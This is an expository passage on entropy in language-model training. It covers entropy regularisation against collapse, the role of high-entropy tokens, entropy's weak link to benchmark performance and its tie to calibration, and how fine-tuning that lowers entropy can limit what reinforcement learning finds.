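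In 2026, researchers still treated entropy as something to manage in training. Jiang and colleagues call entropy regularisation crucial for preventing collapse, and *What Broke & Why* treats entropy as the main indicator of a run's stability. *R^3* points to research showing that a small set of high-entropy tokens, where the reasoning could go in different directions, has a disproportionate effect on variety. Updating only those tokens improved efficiency and generalisation. This suggests preserving entropy where a choice matters instead of raising it everywhere.

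However, high entropy is not a reliable sign of a good model. *Revisiting Entropy* found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, but the relationship between the two varied by task, and entropy was a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. More severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence was a less accurate guide to whether it was right.

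The amount of entropy left after fine-tuning also affects what reinforcement learning can find. If fine-tuning reduces a correct method's probability to one in a million, the model will almost never try it, so the reward can rarely reinforce it. An entropy penalty that improves the fine-tuned model's single answers could therefore make reinforcement learning harder, unless the alternatives it removes are mostly wrong.
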